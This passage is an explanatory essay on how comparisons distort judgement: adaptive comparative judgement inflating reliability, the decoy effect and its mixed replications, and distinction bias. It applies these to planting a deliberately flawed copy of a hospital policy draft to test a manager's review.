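However, the woman's score was only average, so hiring her was worth no more on average than a random draw from the pool. When employers compared her with a weaker man, 57% chose her, compared with 44% when they judged her alone. Part of that increase may have come from correcting the stereotype, and part from the flattering comparison. Bohnet and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that employers don't suspect anyone of adding a poor candidate to make the other look better. An organiser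 who plants a known-bad option has added a poor candidate on purpose, so beating it is no evidence that the draft is good.

### Turning comparisons of essays into a scale

Schools and exam boards can use comparisons to score essays. In comparative judgement, assessors see two essays at a time and say which is better. After many assessors have made many such decisions, a program gives each essay the score that best fits the results. It uses the same formula used in reward models to predict which of two chatbot answers people will choose. An essay scores high by beating other high-scoring essays. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, point out that an assessor's leniency or severity doesn't matter in these comparisons.

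How reliable is the resulting scale? The usual measure is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in essay values that reflects real differences and not error. If *V* is the variance of the values and *E* is the average squared error in estimating them, then

scale separation reliability = (*V* − *E*)/*V*

With *V* = 4 and *E* = 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. This number can be misleading when the program chooses the pairs. In adaptive comparative judgement, the program uses earlier results to match essays that seem about equally good, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. According to RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, Tom Bramley's 2015 simulations showed that pairing essays this way can make reliability look substantially better than it is.

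As an extreme case, suppose assessors compare 16 essays and decide every comparison by tossing a coin. After each round, the program matches essays that have won equally often. After four rounds, one essay has won every time. Its last three opponents had also won every comparison before they met it, so the program rates it as having beaten strong essays, although every result was luck. This spreads the values out more than random pairing would. If the spread raised *V* from 4 to 8 while *E* stayed at 0.8, the reliability would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 without the assessors agreeing any better.

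Vitello and Bramley (2017) examined the same problem in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. One way to measure the inflation is to have assessors compare every essay in a small set with every other, which leaves the program no pairs to choose. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which defends the method's record in schools, accepts that Bramley identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm. RM Compare, which has an obvious interest because it sells software for adaptive comparative judgement, argues that newer research supports sessions that are more efficient and easier to defend.

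A more transparent check is to divide the assessors into two groups, build a scale from each group's decisions and see how closely the two scales agree. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis by Kinnear, Jones and Davies of how researchers use the method, lists this "split-halves" reliability as the other widely used estimate. *Reliability*, guidance from the assessment company No More Marking, calls scale separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends also reporting the agreement between two independent groups.

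A hospital with dozens of draft policies could rank them this way, and lenient managers would do no harm. But even a perfectly reliable ranking has no pass mark. To set one, the hospital would have to include some policies it already knew to be just good enough and see which drafts ranked above them. Two groups of managers could also agree closely because they all preferred fluent drafts.

### The decoy effect

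Siphoning relies on known-bad options taking mistaken choices away from the real draft. Many theories of choice go further and assume that a new option can never make an existing one more popular. This assumption is called regularity:

share choosing *x* from a small set ≥ share choosing *x* after somebody adds another option

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found a way to break it. They gave 153 business students choices such as this one between beers:

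| | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the target but tastes worse, so it is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor, which costs more. Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

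Huber and colleagues offer several explanations for why the decoy raises the target's share. The decoy widens the range of quality from 50–70 to 40–70, so the target's 20-point disadvantage may look smaller. The target is also clearly better than the decoy, and people who want to save effort may choose it for that reason. Making the decoy even worse on the target's weak feature didn't increase the effect, as both versions raised the target's share by about 13 points.

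An organiser who adds a damaged copy of a draft to the options has made a decoy. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two drafts, one stricter and one more convenient in emergencies, and the organiser adds a damaged copy of the convenient one. Managers may then lean towards the convenient draft because it is better than the damaged copy. Almost nobody would choose the damaged copy, so the organiser might conclude that the managers were reading carefully. Adding a similarly damaged copy of each draft should at least make the decoys' influence more even.

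### Does the decoy effect replicate?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubted that the decoy effect matters outside questionnaires that describe options with numbers. They ran 19 studies with more realistic options, such as drinks people could taste and hotel rooms shown in photographs. None showed a decoy effect, and in some the decoy seemed to make the option it resembled less popular. When they added diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop could have been due to chance. They also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with realistic options.

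The decoy's effect seemed to depend on describing the options with numbers. In one of their experiments, 507 people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one, and some also saw a decoy slightly worse than the risky one. When people read the chances of winning as percentages, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, the share hardly changed (24% and 26%). *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) likewise reports much smaller effects with pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions.

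The largest recent test gives the effect more support. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had almost 2,000 people choose among three versions of everyday products. The researchers varied the order and layout of the options and showed the ratings as either numbers or bar charts. People favoured the target in 23 of the 24 combinations, and on average chose it about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar charts and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. But even a bar chart of ratings is much closer to a table of numbers than to a drink or a photograph.

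These studies used different measures, which explains some of the disagreement. Hasan and colleagues compared the target's share with the competitor's. Suppose people split evenly between two options, and after a decoy is added, 48% choose the target, 42% the competitor and 10% the decoy. The target now beats the competitor, but its own share has fallen from 50% to 48%. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably change the balance between the other two options but only weakly raise the target's overall share. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that the target's overall share rose only when the decoy favoured the better brand.

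A planted decoy is therefore more likely to tip a choice between two real drafts than to get a poor draft approved much more often. The risk is probably greatest when managers see scores such as "security 7, convenience 5" and smallest when they read the rules themselves. None of these experiments let people reject every option, so they don't show whether a decoy makes people less willing to do so.

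### Differences that matter only in the comparison

Comparison can also make people care too much about a feature. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each of the other students saw only one figure.

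| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw all four figures | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Saw only this figure | 2.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Students who saw one figure were pleased to have sold any copies and hardly cared how many. Those who saw all four expected large differences between 80, 160 and 240. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias. People who compare options overestimate how much a difference in amount will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. The bias didn't appear when students considered grades instead of sales, presumably because they already knew what each grade was worth.

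The bias can lead to bad choices. In another experiment, with 243 students in China, some could choose between writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% of them chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who had no choice, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.4 against −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4), and the size of the chocolate made no significant difference.

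In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The result about the poems replicated, but FORRT's replication database lists the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

### A mediocre draft next to a terrible one

Suppose the hospital drafts this rule: "Former employees keep access to patient records for 30 days after they leave." The drafter wanted to give the IT department time to close accounts. The rule is mediocre because a nurse dismissed on Monday can still read patients' records on Tuesday. To test the manager, the organiser plants a copy that says 365 days.

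If 20 people leave each month, about 20 former employees have access at any time under the draft and about 240 under the copy. The manager correctly picks the draft, and the organiser records a success. But the manager may also conclude that the draft is strict, since it cuts the number of outsiders with access by more than 90%. Without the copy, the manager might have asked why former employees should have any access at all.

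The manager can't judge whether 30 days is long without a comparison, and the only alternative shown, 365 days, is terrible. The gap between the two draws the manager's attention, but the more important gap is between 30 days and none, which isn't an option on the page. Even if the manager thinks of ending access at once, 0 and 30 may seem close together next to 365. Hsee and Zhang suspect that people underestimate a difference in kind when the two values are close compared with the others shown. In the poem experiment, students who saw all four figures did underestimate the difference between selling no copies and selling 80.

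Judging concrete cases might not expose the fault either. Both versions let in a nurse who left yesterday, so that case doesn't distinguish them and the manager would never see it. The manager would see the case of someone who left two months ago, and their answer would favour the draft.

The hospital could reduce the risk by asking the manager to judge the draft alone first and write down any objection before seeing the copy. It could also plant a fault in a different clause, for example by having the copy let anyone on duty open any record. Then the 30 days wouldn't look short next to a worse number, though the manager might still approve them.
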